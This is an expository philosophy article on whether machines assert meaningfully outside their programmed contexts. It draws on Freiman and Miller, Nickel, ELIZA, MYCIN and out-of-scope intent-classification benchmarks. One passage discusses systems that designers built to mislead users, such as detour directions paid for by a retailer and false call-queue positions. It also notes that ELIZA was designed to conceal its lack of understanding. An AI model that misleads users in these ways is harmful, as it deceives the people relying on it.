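# Meaningful assertion by automated systems outside their designed domain

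## The claim that machines cannot assert outside the contexts they were programmed for

An assertion is a speech act by which someone puts a proposition forward as true, such as that oranges are citrus fruits or that the 9.40 train is running late. Machines now produce many sentences that look and sound like assertions. Loudspeakers announce departures, banks send automatic messages about suspicious payments, phone assistants reply to questions, and algorithms generate some news reports. Whether any of these outputs really is an assertion is a question for the philosophy of language and epistemology (the study of knowledge), where the standard answer has been that only human beings assert.

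Freiman and Miller (2020) argued in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* that machines can assert after a fashion, but differently from humans, partly because machine assertion is "prescripted and context restricted". They wrote that computers at the time could not easily "make meaningful relevant assertions in contexts for which they were not programmed". The systems they discussed included airport announcements and a telephone booking agent. Systems that learn from data can now produce text on almost any subject, so it matters how much of the claim was about machines in general and how much was only about those of 2020.

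### Content and force

The sentences "There is beer in the fridge", "Is there a beer in the fridge?" and "Put a beer in the fridge!" all concern beer and a fridge, but a speaker would use the first to inform, the second to ask and the third to give an order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* uses examples of this kind to separate content, the proposition that a sentence expresses, from force, what a speaker does with that proposition.

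A declarative sentence does not always have the force of an assertion. According to the logician Gottlob Frege, someone who asserts "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" utters the words "it is raining" without asserting that it is raining. Likewise, an actor who says on stage that he is in the biology department does not assert that he is there. A sentence on a screen or from a loudspeaker may therefore be meaningful without being an assertion.

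In *How To Do Things with Words* (1962), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin divided the act of saying something, which he called the locutionary act, into three layers: making certain noises, uttering words of a language in a grammatical order, and using those words with a more or less definite sense and reference. A speaker can manage one layer without the next. A monkey that makes a noise just like "go" has not uttered the word, and a person can read out a Latin sentence without knowing what it means.

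Asserting, asking, warning and ordering are what Austin called illocutionary acts, acts that someone performs *in* saying something. When a person calls out "It is going to charge", it may be clear what they are talking about but unclear whether they are giving a warning or just making a remark. Austin distinguished illocutionary acts from perlocutionary acts, which produce effects on the hearer, such as alarm or conviction.

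Austin also thought that an illocutionary act succeeds only if the audience hears it and takes it in the right sense. This is plausible for warning but less so for asserting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry points out, if Bill says that the station is closed after Lisa has left the room, he has failed to tell her so, but he has still asserted it.

In *The definition of assertion*, Marsili (2024) defines asserting a proposition as committing to its truth by explicitly presenting it as true. The commitment separates assertions from guesses. If someone says "I guess that Luca kissed Mara", the question "Is that true?" is slightly odd and the speaker can dismiss it, whereas someone who flatly states that Luca kissed Mara owes a reply. Explicit presentation is harder to pin down. An obsolete label on a bottle still describes the contents in a weak sense, though nobody uses it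 to describe them any longer, and some machine output may present propositions as true only in that sense.

Testimony is closely related to assertion. Epistemologists use the term for cases in which a hearer learns something from another's word, and they treat saying, telling or asserting as its primary speech act. Not everything learned from an utterance is learned from testimony. In an example from *Testimonial knowledge*, a woman sings "I have a soprano voice" in a soprano voice, and a listener comes to believe it purely from the sound. Some philosophers equate testimony with assertion, and others treat it as one kind of assertion. All sides accept that whatever can testify can assert, so Freiman and Miller use the two words interchangeably.

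### Quasi-assertion

Automated announcements are a difficult case for a theory that reserves testimony for people. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, whom Freiman and Miller discuss, called railway announcements "fake testimony", yet she accepted that a traveller who learns that the voice is automatic still has her reason to believe it, since the announcement relays what is known. Freiman and Miller started from this partial concession. They asked why a gate announcement should be an assertion when an airline employee makes it but not when a computer produces the same words through the same loudspeaker.

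Their answer is the notion of quasi-assertion, or quasi-testimony. An output is a quasi-assertion in a given context of use if and only if it meets these conditions:

- It is the linguistic output of an instrument or machine. Photographs, ultrasound images and ECG graphs drop out here.
- Someone designed and constructed the machine to produce this output.
- The machine produces the output in a manner that sufficiently resembles testimony "phenomenologically", that is, in the experience of the person who hears or reads it.
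- The output conforms to an epistemic norm (a standard of truth, evidence or reliability) that derives from the norm for human testimony in the same context, or is sufficiently similar to it.

The announcement over a loudspeaker is the typical case. The date stamp on a photograph is less obvious, but people immediately read its row of numbers as a statement of when the picture was taken. The purpose of this resemblance to human assertion is to let users recognise which standards apply to the output and so adopt what Freiman and Miller call quasi-trust, which rests on what the machine ought to do as well as on its past record. They considered and rejected the stricter condition that a machine can assert only if it is capable of insincerity.

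If "conforms" in the definition means strict conformity, a false or poorly supported announcement is not a quasi-assertion, even though a person's careless assertion is still an assertion. Freiman and Miller probably mean something looser, because they speak of holding the output to the relevant norms and accept that a date stamp can be false.

The other phrase, "this output", matters more. If it refers to a particular sentence, then a sentence that no designer anticipated cannot be a quasi-assertion, and the restriction to programmed contexts follows from the definition alone. If it refers to a kind of output, such as replies to travellers' questions, then a system could produce an unforeseen sentence that still falls within its design, and whether machines can do this well is an empirical question. Freiman and Miller present the restriction as a fact about technology, which fits the second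 reading better.

### The four differences

Freiman and Miller use the prefix "quasi" to mark four differences they see between human and machine assertion. One is that people can make assertions playfully. Passengers recognise the joke when a flight attendant announces that anybody found smoking in the lavatory will be taken off the aircraft immediately, but Freiman and Miller wrote that machines could not yet generate or understand such assertions. Another difference is in the errors they make. Automatic checks detect irregularities without assessing whether a figure makes sense, so a card system once charged a man 81 billion US dollars for a tank of petrol, a mistake no human cashier would make. A third difference is moral, because testimony, unlike quasi-testimony, comes from a human being with moral worth.

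The remaining difference, second in their list, is that machine assertion follows a script and stays within a context, and computers have trouble when the context changes. As evidence, Freiman and Miller wrote that the best programs for the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone, still relied on changing the subject or feigning misunderstanding when they met something unintelligible. They also wrote that Google Duplex, a system announced in 2018 for making phone calls on a user's behalf, could handle a "scripted" scenario such as booking a restaurant table but could not, "in all likelihood", skilfully answer an out-of-context question or come up with an associative joke. They hedged because they reported no test and were making a reasonable guess about a new product.

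Google's description supports half of that guess, that the domain was intentionally restricted. Leviathan and Matias (2018) wrote in *Google Duplex* that the system worked only in closed domains, narrow enough for its makers to explore extensively, and could not carry out general conversations. When a task was beyond it, such as scheduling an unusually complex appointment, a self-monitoring component passed the call to a human operator.

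The word "scripted" fits Duplex less well. At its core was a recurrent neural network, a program that processes a sequence step by step and whose behaviour depends on numerical settings fitted to examples. Google trained it on anonymised phone conversations. To work out a reply, the system used the recognised speech, features of the audio, the history of the conversation and details such as the service the user wanted. It needed all this because callers are hard to follow: "OK for 4" may mean four o'clock or four people, and the clue may lie several sentences back. The way Duplex was extended to a new domain also counts against the word "scripted". Experienced operators monitored its live calls and corrected its behaviour as it went, until it performed well enough to work unsupervised. Leviathan and Matias give no success rates beyond the statement that the system completed the majority of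 its tasks without human involvement. Because theirs is also a developer's announcement, it is weak evidence of the system's quality, though good evidence of how it worked.

Duplex therefore shows that a system can be restricted to a context without following a script, though Freiman and Miller joined the two properties. This makes the phrase "contexts for which they were not programmed" ambiguous. For a scripted system, it means situations for which nobody wrote a rule. Nobody writes rules case by case for a learned system, so the phrase has to mean something else, perhaps situations unlike the training examples or uses that the makers never intended.

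### How long the restriction is supposed to last

Freiman and Miller state that the differences "are not a priori", since they reflect the current state of technology and do not follow from the concepts of machine and assertion. Still, they predict that the differences "are here to stay" as long as these machines remain digital and run code, even if processors become much faster and storage much larger. They also accept that this prediction may turn out to be wrong. If machines come to make unscripted and playful assertions, transcend context, monitor their errors intelligently or develop a consciousness that gives them moral worth, philosophers will, on their view, have to rethink the notion of quasi-testimony.

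The claim that machines cannot assert outside the contexts they were programmed for is weak, at least where it concerns scripting. A machine can run code without following a script for what to say. Programmers can write code that fits a system to examples and then generates sentences from the result, without having written or foreseen any of those sentences. Duplex was already a digital machine of this type, though a narrow one. The fact that digital machines run code does not settle whether they must stay bound to a context.

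René Descartes made a version of this claim in 1637. In the fifth part of the *Discourse on the Method*, he allowed that a machine in human shape might utter words suited to what someone did to it, such as asking what you want when you touch it in one place and crying out that you are hurting it when you touch it in another. But he could not conceive of it arranging words in varied ways to reply to the sense of whatever anyone said in its presence, as even the dullest human being can. He argued that human reason is a universal instrument that serves in every kind of situation, whereas a machine needs a special arrangement of its parts for each action, and no machine could in practice hold enough arrangements for all the occasions of life.

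Freiman and Miller say that history refuted Descartes because he thought it inconceivable that a machine could give meaningful verbal responses. This is a little too quick, since Descartes expected machines to manage a fixed set of fitting replies, and an airport announcement is therefore not a counterexample to his view. He denied that they could manage an open range of replies, which is close to what Freiman and Miller themselves deny. His reason is also more specific than theirs, because it would be refuted by a single mechanism that could handle many situations without separate provision for each.

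### Five questions inside one phrase

Suppose that a traveller in a wheelchair asks the information point at a railway station whether the lift at platform 4 is working. The station could have built the information point in any of three ways:

- (a) a recording, in which an announcer's voice states that lifts serve all platforms;
- (b) a program that fills sentence templates from a timetable, such as "The [time] train to [place] leaves from platform [number]";
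- (c) a language model that receives the timetable together with the traveller's question.

A language model is a program that takes in text, computes how probable each possible next piece is, and writes by adding one piece at a time. Its makers train it on very large collections of writing, and usually adjust it further to respond helpfully to questions and instructions.

The timetable lists trains, times and platforms but contains nothing about lifts. The recording plays the same sentence whether or not the lift is working. The template program has no template for lifts, so it may produce an apology, or pick up the words "platform 4" and read out the next departure. The language model may produce "Yes, the lift at platform 4 is working", a sentence that nobody at the station wrote, or it may produce a sentence stating that the timetable has no information about lifts. Asking whether any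 of these systems has made a "meaningful relevant assertion" combines at least five questions, and a reply can do well on some of them and badly on others.

An automated system's output may fail to express a proposition. Suppose the station adds a live signal from the lift and a new template, but a fault makes the loudspeaker read the template aloud with its gaps unfilled: "The lift at platform is". The voice and topic are right, and the machine has all the information needed for a good reply, but the output isn't a complete proposition, so it can't be true or false.

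To assert a proposition, a speaker must put it forward as true. An engineer testing a loudspeaker might play "The lift at platform 4 is working" just as a traveller asks whether it is. The engineer can see on a panel that the lift is working, and the sentence happens to answer the question. But the engineer is checking the sound, not telling anyone anything, so the words have content but lack the force of an assertion.

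The template program's "The 10.15 train leaves from platform 4" is meaningful, true and well supported by the timetable, but it is irrelevant to someone who asked about a lift. In human conversation, this would be a familiar lapse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), hearers expect assertions to be truthful, relevant and informative, following the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation.

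A relevant and well-founded reply can still be false, for example if the lift's motor has failed in the few seconds since its signal showed normal running. Conversely, the recording's sentence can be true without being well founded. It is true on a day when every lift works, but it would also have played on a day when none did, so its truth gives the traveller no reason to rely on it. The recording lacks warrant, the evidence or reliability that makes it proper to assert something.

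Philosophers disagree about how much warrant an assertion needs. Timothy Williamson proposed that one must assert only what one knows. Since nobody can know a falsehood, the report about the lift that has just failed would then be improper, however good the signal was. Others hold that a justified belief is enough, which would make the report proper though false. The second view separates truth from warrant more clearly, but on both views an assertion that is true only by luck, like the recording's, lacks sufficient warrant.

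Freiman and Miller had in mind a failure of relevance. A program that changes the subject when asked an unfamiliar question fails in this way, and so does the template program that reads out a departure time. The language model's answer, "Yes, the lift at platform 4 is working", is relevant and expresses a proposition. Whether anyone puts it forward as true is open to dispute. Perhaps the system does, or the railway company does through the system, as a company speaks through a spokesman, or nobody does. The answer may or may not be true, and nothing in the timetable warrants it. The traveller can tell at once that a departure time does not answer her question, but a fluent "yes" gives her no way to tell whether the system had any information about the lift.

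## What a fixed script can assert, and what happens when the context changes

### How a template produces a sentence

The template program at the station's information point uses a database, a rule and a sentence with gaps. One row of the database might record a departure at 10.15, the destination York, platform 4 and the status "on time". The rule links states of the database to sentences. For example, ten minutes before a departure whose status is "on time", the program selects its departure template and copies the time, destination and platform number from the row into the gaps. A synthetic voice reads the completed sentence aloud.

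No one has to write the finished sentence. If the station has 12 platforms and 40 destinations, and trains can leave at any of the 1,440 minutes in a day, this one template yields 12 × 40 × 1,440 = 691,200 different sentences. But each sentence only gives the departure time and platform of a train to some destination. Adding 40 destinations would double the total, and the program still couldn't answer a question about the lift.

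Most of the 691,200 sentences are false on any given day. If 300 trains leave, 300 of the sentences are true, or about one in 2,300. The program picks out the true ones because its designer built it so that the sentence is true whenever the row is correct and the equipment works. That design warrants the announcements, even those the designer never thought of individually.

*Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (Nickel, 2013) describes a more elaborate use of templates in programs that give route directions. The program computes a route from a digital map as a series of named points and distances, then inserts the names into a sentence template for each segment. Directions produced this simply are repetitive and hard to remember, so designers add landmarks, group the steps into larger parts and adjust the wording to what the driver already knows. In Nickel's example, Google Maps could almost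 instantly provide directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, down to a roundabout after a left turn in step 110, and quite possibly no human had ever considered the content of those directions before.

Nickel attributes much of this success to the map. People have laid out and named roads for millennia, and cartographers and programmers have turned the result into regular data. Similarly, railway staff numbered the station's platforms and scheduled its trains before anyone wrote a template. A template has little to draw on where nobody has done this kind of preparation. The programs that Nickel discusses therefore work in what he calls "narrow contexts of speech", and do not generally comment on the scenery or joke about street names.

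Within such a context, designers can script more than literal meaning. Nickel imagines a computer-generated letter that informs a patient of a diagnosis after a cancer test. It contains the words "We are sorry to deliver bad news" and never states that the patient has cancer, but the patient understands. The designer can count on this because everyone who receives the letter has just had the test. If the hospital later used the same words in letters about cancelled appointments, they would still be grammatical and might even be true, but some patients would wrongly conclude that they had cancer.

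### Williams' machine and Nickel's speech actants

An output may be warranted and meaningful and still not be an assertion. In a 1973 essay on whether people can decide what to believe, the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a machine needs certain capacities before it can believe or assert anything. Nickel lists these as the abilities to distinguish statements from hypotheses, draw inferences, gather information about its surroundings, adapt its statements to that information, and be insincere.

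The machine that Williams imagined cannot be insincere, because there is "a direct route" from its internal state to what it prints. If it is in the state that normally leads it to print that p, and it prints something else, it has broken down. It has not tried to make anyone believe something it does not believe, since its makers gave it no way to do that. Williams therefore wanted heavy scare quotes around the word "assertion" for this machine. On his view, to assert is to decide to say something, which may or may not match what one believes.

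The station's template program fits this description closely. If the row has platform 4 and the loudspeaker announces platform 14, the railway calls an engineer. But the direct route from the row to the loudspeaker also makes the announcement useful. Nothing along that route has motives, so the traveller can rely on the announcement without wondering about them.

Nickel considered Williams' conditions too strict for his own purpose, which was to find out when a machine is the source of a message and when it only transmits one. He coined the term "speech actant" for any original source of a linguistic message, human or not. An entity is a speech actant if it produces meaningful messages under five conditions:

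1. The entity causes the content and force of the message, and its own inferences and generation of language shape them.
2. It delivers the message actively, by uttering it.
3. It is usually sensitive to the standards for evaluating the utterance in the contexts where it delivers it, such as relevance.
4. If it presents something as true, it usually responds to the relevant evidence, to its own related representations and behaviour, and to the truth.
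5. The message could in principle be insincere, in the sense that it departs "by design" from the norms of assertion.

A thermometer fails the first condition. Its reading depends reliably on the temperature, and it could even spell out that reading in words, but it does not infer anything or combine propositions. Nickel also excludes a drive-through restaurant sign that reads "You are our (nth) drive-thru customer" and adds one to the number for each car. The sign produces a new, true sentence for every driver, but it does too little with its information to count as the sentence's author. He excludes translation and summarising programs for a different reason. They manipulate language in complex ways, but their function is to pass on messages that somebody else has formulated.

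Nickel's reasoning depends partly on whether people can predict the output. Someone who knows the temperature can predict a thermometer's reading, but no engineer could have predicted the directions to Irkutsk, because they depend on a vast database and a complex algorithm. This is a difference of degree, and Nickel accepts that originality has no obvious threshold. The station's template program is nearly as predictable as the drive-through sign. It has three gaps instead of one, but anyone who can see the timetable row can predict the sentence. By Nickel's test, then, a plain departure announcement is almost entirely the work of the people who wrote the template and the timetable.

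Freiman and Miller, by contrast, treat such an announcement as the typical quasi-assertion. Both accounts can be right, because Nickel asks where the content comes from, whereas Freiman and Miller ask how listeners take the output and which norms it has to meet. A newsreader who reads someone else's text contributes no content either, but viewers may still hold the broadcast to a standard of truth.

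Nickel's third condition matters most for a change of context. It requires only that a speech actant usually be sensitive to relevance "in the contexts of delivery", so a route program can qualify even if it can talk only about routes. Nickel compares such a program to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She has to cope with prices and brands but doesn't need an adult's general competence. The comparison makes it plausible that a restricted speaker is still a speaker, but it is less helpful for cases where someone in the shop asks her something the errand did not cover. A child can reply that she doesn't know, while a program can do so only if somebody has built in that reply.

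### The dispute about insincerity

Nickel's fifth condition is a reply to Williams. Suppose a coffee retailer pays the engineers of a car navigation system to misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass its shops. The system's function is to state the fastest route, which sets a norm for its directions. The engineers know this norm and deliberately make the system violate it. Nickel calls the resulting directions insincere. Explaining why they are wrong requires referring to the design, because no mechanical fault accounts for the error.

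Freiman and Miller add that a caller who hears "your call is third in line" may not be third, because the designers may have chosen the number to keep people from hanging up. Freiman and Miller learned this privately from an engineer at a company that develops such systems, so it is evidence that the practice exists but not that it is common. They also report that car manufacturers design speedometers to overstate speed, for safety and liability reasons.

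It is doubtful that the machine itself is insincere here. The engineers could carry out the coffee retailer's wishes by letting the program compute the fastest route and then replacing it with a detour, or by falsifying the travel times in the map so that the program computes the detour as the fastest route. Only the first method makes the program's output differ from what it computed, which might look a little like lying. Both methods mislead the driver equally, and Nickel's condition gives the same result for both because it depends on the designers' purpose. Williams would count neither as insincere assertion, since the machine does not decide to say what it does not believe in either case. Nickel therefore shows that people can deceive others through a machine and that users can judge its output by a norm of truthfulness, but not that machines have the capacity Williams thought they lacked.

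The philosopher Billy Wheeler, whose argument Freiman and Miller discuss, gave another reason to require a capacity for insincerity. He argued that members of a community that shares knowledge must be able to deceive and withhold information, as scientists do when they race to be first with a result. He also argued that people can trust a speaker, rather than merely rely on it, only if they know it can deceive. In experiments he discusses, people who played games with deceptive robots treated them as human players. But this result concerns how people react to robots, and it does not show that a source must be able to deceive in order to make an assertion.

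Freiman and Miller reject the requirement, using the example of an airport loudspeaker. A gate announcement has the same function, sounds the same and gives passengers knowledge for the same reason whether an employee or a computer makes it. The employee, unlike the computer, could have lied, but Freiman and Miller don't consider this a good reason to count only her announcement as an assertion.

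This objection is stronger against Wheeler than against Nickel, who requires only that a message could "in principle" be insincere. Freiman and Miller note that this phrase could mean either that the machine itself has a capacity for insincerity or only that someone could design it to produce false messages. They accept the condition in the second, weaker sense. The loudspeaker meets this weaker condition, because an airline could easily program it to announce a departure time that staff know is too early, to keep passengers near the gate. A better reason to exclude gate announcements from Nickel's class of speech actants would be that a simple template contributes so little to their content.

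Fricker accepted "fake testimony" as a basis for belief because it relays what is known. Freiman and Miller ask who knows it. Often it is a person, such as the controller who assigned the gate. But if a scheduling program assigned the gate a second ago, perhaps nobody knows it until the loudspeaker announces it, though the announcement is no less reliable. Fricker's test also doesn't require relevance, which matters outside the script, because a departure time passes the test even when the traveller has asked about a lift.

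### ELIZA's evasions

False queue numbers and paid detours mislead people by design. When the context changes, though, a script may fail because its designer never considered the case. What it does then depends on how the program matches inputs to outputs.

ELIZA, an early conversation program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, followed a script. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) used the word "script" for the keywords and rules that govern one class of conversation. He kept the script separate from the program, so the program could also run scripts in Welsh and German. His main script made the program respond roughly like a psychotherapist.

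The program scans the user's sentence for keywords, some of which outrank others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "I" and "everybody" may both be keywords. A script that ranks "everybody" higher produces "Who in particular are you thinking of" instead of a flat "You say you know everybody laughed at you". To build the reply, the program tries the patterns attached to the keyword until one fits. The pattern (0 YOU 0 ME), in which 0 stands for any number of words, divides "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The rule "What makes you think I 3 you" then replaces the 3 with the third part, which gives "What makes you think I hate you".

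None of these steps depends on what the inserted words mean. Weizenbaum compared the procedure to a foreigner with a good ear who has understood only "I am" and politely replies "How long have you been", then repeats the words that came next. The rule produces a sympathetic question when someone types "I am very unhappy these days", but it also turns "I am the 10.15 to York" into the nonsensical "How long have you been the 10.15 to York".

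Many sentences contain no keyword, and Weizenbaum provided two ways to respond to them. Every script must include a reserved entry called NONE, which matches any text and produces remarks without content, such as "Please go on" or "I see". *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024), which describes the same algorithm in modern terms, calls this the null template. The program also has a small memory. When "my" is the highest-ranked keyword in a sentence, the program stores a transformed copy of the sentence, which it may use later when the user's input has no keyword. In the published sample conversation, the user first mentions that her boyfriend made her come. Much later she types only "Bullies", and ELIZA outputs a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come. No rule connects bullies with boyfriends, although the reply seems perceptive.

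That conversation was apparently not touched up. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes running original code found in Weizenbaum's archives with his published script, after correcting some typing errors. The program reproduced the 1966 conversation except in two places.

ELIZA can reply to remarks on almost any subject because it makes almost no assertions. Most of its outputs are questions, invitations to continue or echoes of what the user has just typed. Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because such replies are normal there. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking, not that he knows nothing about boats. ELIZA's user likewise supplies the knowledge that the program lacks. In one of Weizenbaum's illustrations, the keyword "what" leads to replies such as "Why do you ask", which is a normal response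 from a therapist but would be useless at a railway information point to someone who wants to know what platform the York train leaves from.

Weizenbaum wrote that one of ELIZA's main objectives so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding, and that a program meant for real communication would have to reveal its misunderstandings so that the user could correct them. He thought a program's ability to draw valid conclusions from what the user tells it was a better test of understanding than its ability to keep a conversation going. ELIZA could not draw such conclusions, because it discarded every input except the few sentences in its memory. Some users were still very hard to convince that it was not human. Freiman and Miller cite programs that used the same method half a century later, changing the subject or feigning misunderstanding.

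### MYCIN and the cholera patient

Unlike ELIZA, MYCIN had to give definite answers. This 1970s program advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. It asked about the patient's symptoms, laboratory results and suspected bacteria, then recommended a course of antibiotics. According to McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians when used as intended, and about as well as specialists in bacterial diseases. A recommendation is not quite a plain statement of fact, but a doctor who receives one will take it as a claim that the treatment is the right one.

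MYCIN consisted of production rules, each with a pattern and an action. If the pattern matched the information in the database, the program carried out the action, such as asking another question or recommending a drug. McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford, began his analysis with the program's ontology, the things its variables could stand for. These included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Even patients were not properly part of the ontology, because the program never compared one with another.

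McCarthy then considered what happens if a user tells MYCIN that the patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines. The program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before then. Later in the lecture, in *Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy explains that while the antibiotic is working, the damage to the intestines causes a loss of fluids that is likely to be fatal.

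The doctors who supplied MYCIN's rules had thought about the effects of the treatments, but the rules went straight from findings to treatment without forecasting how the patient would fare. The program therefore contained neither the doctors' reasoning nor any assumptions behind it, such as that a patient who gets the right antibiotic will live long enough for it to work. That assumption fails for untreated cholera. MYCIN could not detect the failure or warn the doctor using it, because it had no way to represent a patient's death or the course of an illness over time.

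McCarthy also mentions a gap that MYCIN handled very differently. Scientists came to understand the bacteria behind Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, and when users typed in bacteria that were new to it, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response". The program therefore detected when an input was outside its vocabulary, but it did not detect when its vocabulary still applied and its designers' assumptions no longer held.

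One might fairly object, as far as the patient's safety goes, that no competent doctor would be misled. McCarthy expected the physician to know that cholera patients need treatment for diarrhoea, and in the discussion after the lecture he confirmed that the physician is supposed to supply the common sense. He was undecided whether MYCIN itself needed any. But relying on the physician means that someone outside the program has to notice when its advice no longer fits the case.

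MYCIN's omission is worse because people expect a human adviser to mention anything urgent. McCarthy illustrates a similar convention with a man who orders a cage for his bird. If the builder leaves off the top, a judge will side with the customer, because one may assume that a bird can fly unless somebody says otherwise. If the builder puts on a top and the customer complains that his bird is a penguin, the judge will side with the builder, because the customer should have said so. Likewise, a doctor who asks a specialist for a treatment and is told only "two weeks of tetracycline" may assume that nothing else is urgent.

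Adding a rule about fluids would fix the advice for cholera. But McCarthy doubted that production rules could adequately represent everyday facts, because such a rule contains a fact only as part of one procedure. People can use the fact that colliding objects often make a noise to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to explain one they heard. A rule supports only the use it was written for. The station's template has the same weakness. The row for the 10.15 to York shows that a train will be standing at platform 4 just before it leaves, but the program can't use that row to tell a maintenance worker whether the platform will be empty at 10.14, because it has no template for that answer.

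Outside its script, a system may refuse, evade, or make a misplaced assertion. "Unrecognized response" is a refusal, which is unhelpful but makes clear that the user has to look elsewhere. "Please go on" is an evasion, because it gives no answer and hides that fact. The tetracycline advice is a misplaced assertion, one that would be proper in another situation but is wrong or irrelevant in this one. A departure time given to someone who asked about a lift is obviously misplaced, but MYCIN's advice on cholera looks just like its good advice, and only someone who already knows about cholera can tell the difference.

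A scripted system can refuse when an input fits none of its rules, but it produces a misplaced assertion when the input fits the wrong rule. If designers loosen the patterns to recognize more phrasings, the system will refuse fewer questions that it could have answered, but it will also accept more questions from outside its domain.

### Out-of-scope questions to task chatbots

Researchers have measured this trade-off in the chatbots that banks and other companies use for routine requests. Such a chatbot usually has a list of intents, fixed in advance, which are things a user might want, such as a bank balance or a transfer. A classifier trained on examples of how people express each intent assigns each query to one of them, and the chatbot then carries out the matching action or gives the matching reply. An out-of-scope query is one that a user might reasonably make but that belongs to no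 intent on the list.

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, pointed out that earlier test collections mostly contained only queries with a correct label, so nobody could use them to measure how often a chatbot answers a question it should have turned away. They paid online workers to write short requests and assembled 23,700, of which 22,500 cover 150 intents in ten domains, including banking, travel and cooking. The other 1,200 are out of scope, for example "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom". Even when the researchers gave workers prompts meant to produce out-of-scope queries, only about 69% of the results qualified, and experts had to check them against all 150 intents.

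Larson and colleagues tried three methods of catching out-of-scope queries. One adds a 151st class for these queries and trains the classifier on examples of them. Another rejects a query if the classifier's probability for its best guess is below a threshold. The third uses a separate first stage to decide whether the query is in scope at all. Their main measure was out-of-scope recall, the share of out-of-scope queries that the system recognises as such. They prioritised it because every miss gives the user a completely wrong response, whereas rejecting an in-scope query only leads the user to try again.

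The best classifier for known intents was BERT, a neural network first trained to predict missing words in ordinary text. With 100 out-of-scope training examples and a 151st class for such queries, it identified 96.9% of in-scope queries correctly but only 40.3% of out-of-scope ones. A probability threshold raised the out-of-scope figure to 52.3%. With 250 out-of-scope examples, the best result for any system was 66%, so 340 of the 1,000 out-of-scope test queries still received an answer meant for something else. Training on a 151st class probably has limited benefit because its queries, on subjects as different as sports results and address books, have nothing in common except that they are absent from the list of known intents.

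Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, repeated the test with newer systems. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, the list of intents and the option to answer that a query was out of scope, but no training examples. For comparison, they trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on the full training data. The table compares their results with those from 2019 that used a 151st class and the same number of out-of-scope training examples, 250.

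| System | Source | In-scope queries classified correctly | Out-of-scope queries recognised | Misplaced answers per 1,000 out-of-scope queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastText, a simple neural classifier | Larson and colleagues | 89.2% | 32.2% | 678 |
| Rasa, a chatbot toolkit | Larson and colleagues | 90.9% | 66.0% | 340 |
| BERT | Larson and colleagues | 96.7% | 59.2% | 408 |
| RoBERTa | Rodrigues and Vas | 96.0% | 58.1% | 419 |
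| Claude Haiku 4.5, without training examples | Rodrigues and Vas | 89.2% | 85.6% | 144 |

Trained BERT-type classifiers therefore did no better in 2026 than in 2019, and the language model made far fewer misplaced assertions than any of them. Rodrigues and Vas describe its in-scope accuracy as comparable, but it was almost seven points below RoBERTa's. Over all 5,500 test queries, the two systems made nearly the same number of errors, about 630 for the language model and 600 for RoBERTa, but of different types. Judging from the published scores, the language model rejected about 160 in-scope queries, against about ten for RoBERTa. If wrong answers do much more harm than needless refusals, the language model is the better choice, but it may not be in a narrow domain with plenty of labelled examples. On a standard set of flight enquiries, it classified 84.1% correctly and RoBERTa 95.9%, though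 part of this gap comes from the set's awkward compound labels.

*Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) argues that large language models have more trouble than smaller ones with out-of-scope queries when there are many intents, and reports that all the large models tested improved when they had fewer intents to choose from. The study used conversations among several people, so its results do not directly contradict those for single queries to a chatbot.

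Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, tried to define a script's limits geometrically. A small network turns each query into a list of 384 numbers, so that queries with similar meanings tend to lie close together. The known examples of each intent form two clusters, and each cluster gets a radius r = μ + λσ, where μ is the average distance of its examples from the centre, σ is the standard deviation of those distances and λ adjusts the boundary's width. The system divides a new query's distance d from each centre by that cluster's radius and takes the smallest result, s = min(d/r). It accepts the query if s is at most 1, and otherwise rejects it as out of scope.

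The method outperformed the older ones Xu and colleagues compared it with by 0.85% to 17.12% on a score that combines the precision and recall of its rejections. But every method's score fell as the number of known intents grew. Xu and colleagues attribute this to overlap, because when a script covers more intents, more out-of-scope queries lie close to one of them. The score itself may account for part of the fall, because treating more intents as known leaves fewer out-of-scope queries, and the score tends to drop when its target is rarer.

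Rodrigues and Vas also tested what happens when a company replaces its whole list of intents. They divided the 150 intents between two imaginary applications and trained RoBERTa on the first 75. It classified 96.8% of queries correctly for the first application and none for the second, because a classifier cannot output a label it does not have. The language model received the relevant list each time and scored about 94% on both applications. It could take on a new domain from a written description, without new training examples.

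In all these tests, however, the systems only chose a label. In an ordinary task chatbot, people write the replies or the templates for them. With perfect out-of-scope detection, such a chatbot would refuse to answer the traveller who asked about the lift instead of reading out a departure time. To tell her whether the lift is working, it would also need information about the lift and a way to form a sentence that nobody had scripted.

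## Whether the words keep their meaning in unfamiliar contexts

The language model's reply at the station, "Yes, the lift at platform 4 is working", seems to be about a particular lift. Whether it is about that lift is a question about the reply's content, and it comes before the question of whether anyone asserts that content.

Metasemantic theories, which explain what gives words their meaning, differ on this sentence and on whether it matters that the traveller's question fell outside the range the station had planned for.

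### The argument from speakers' intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models' outputs are meaningless, however useful people find them. They reason that a sentence has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has the right kind of intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions.

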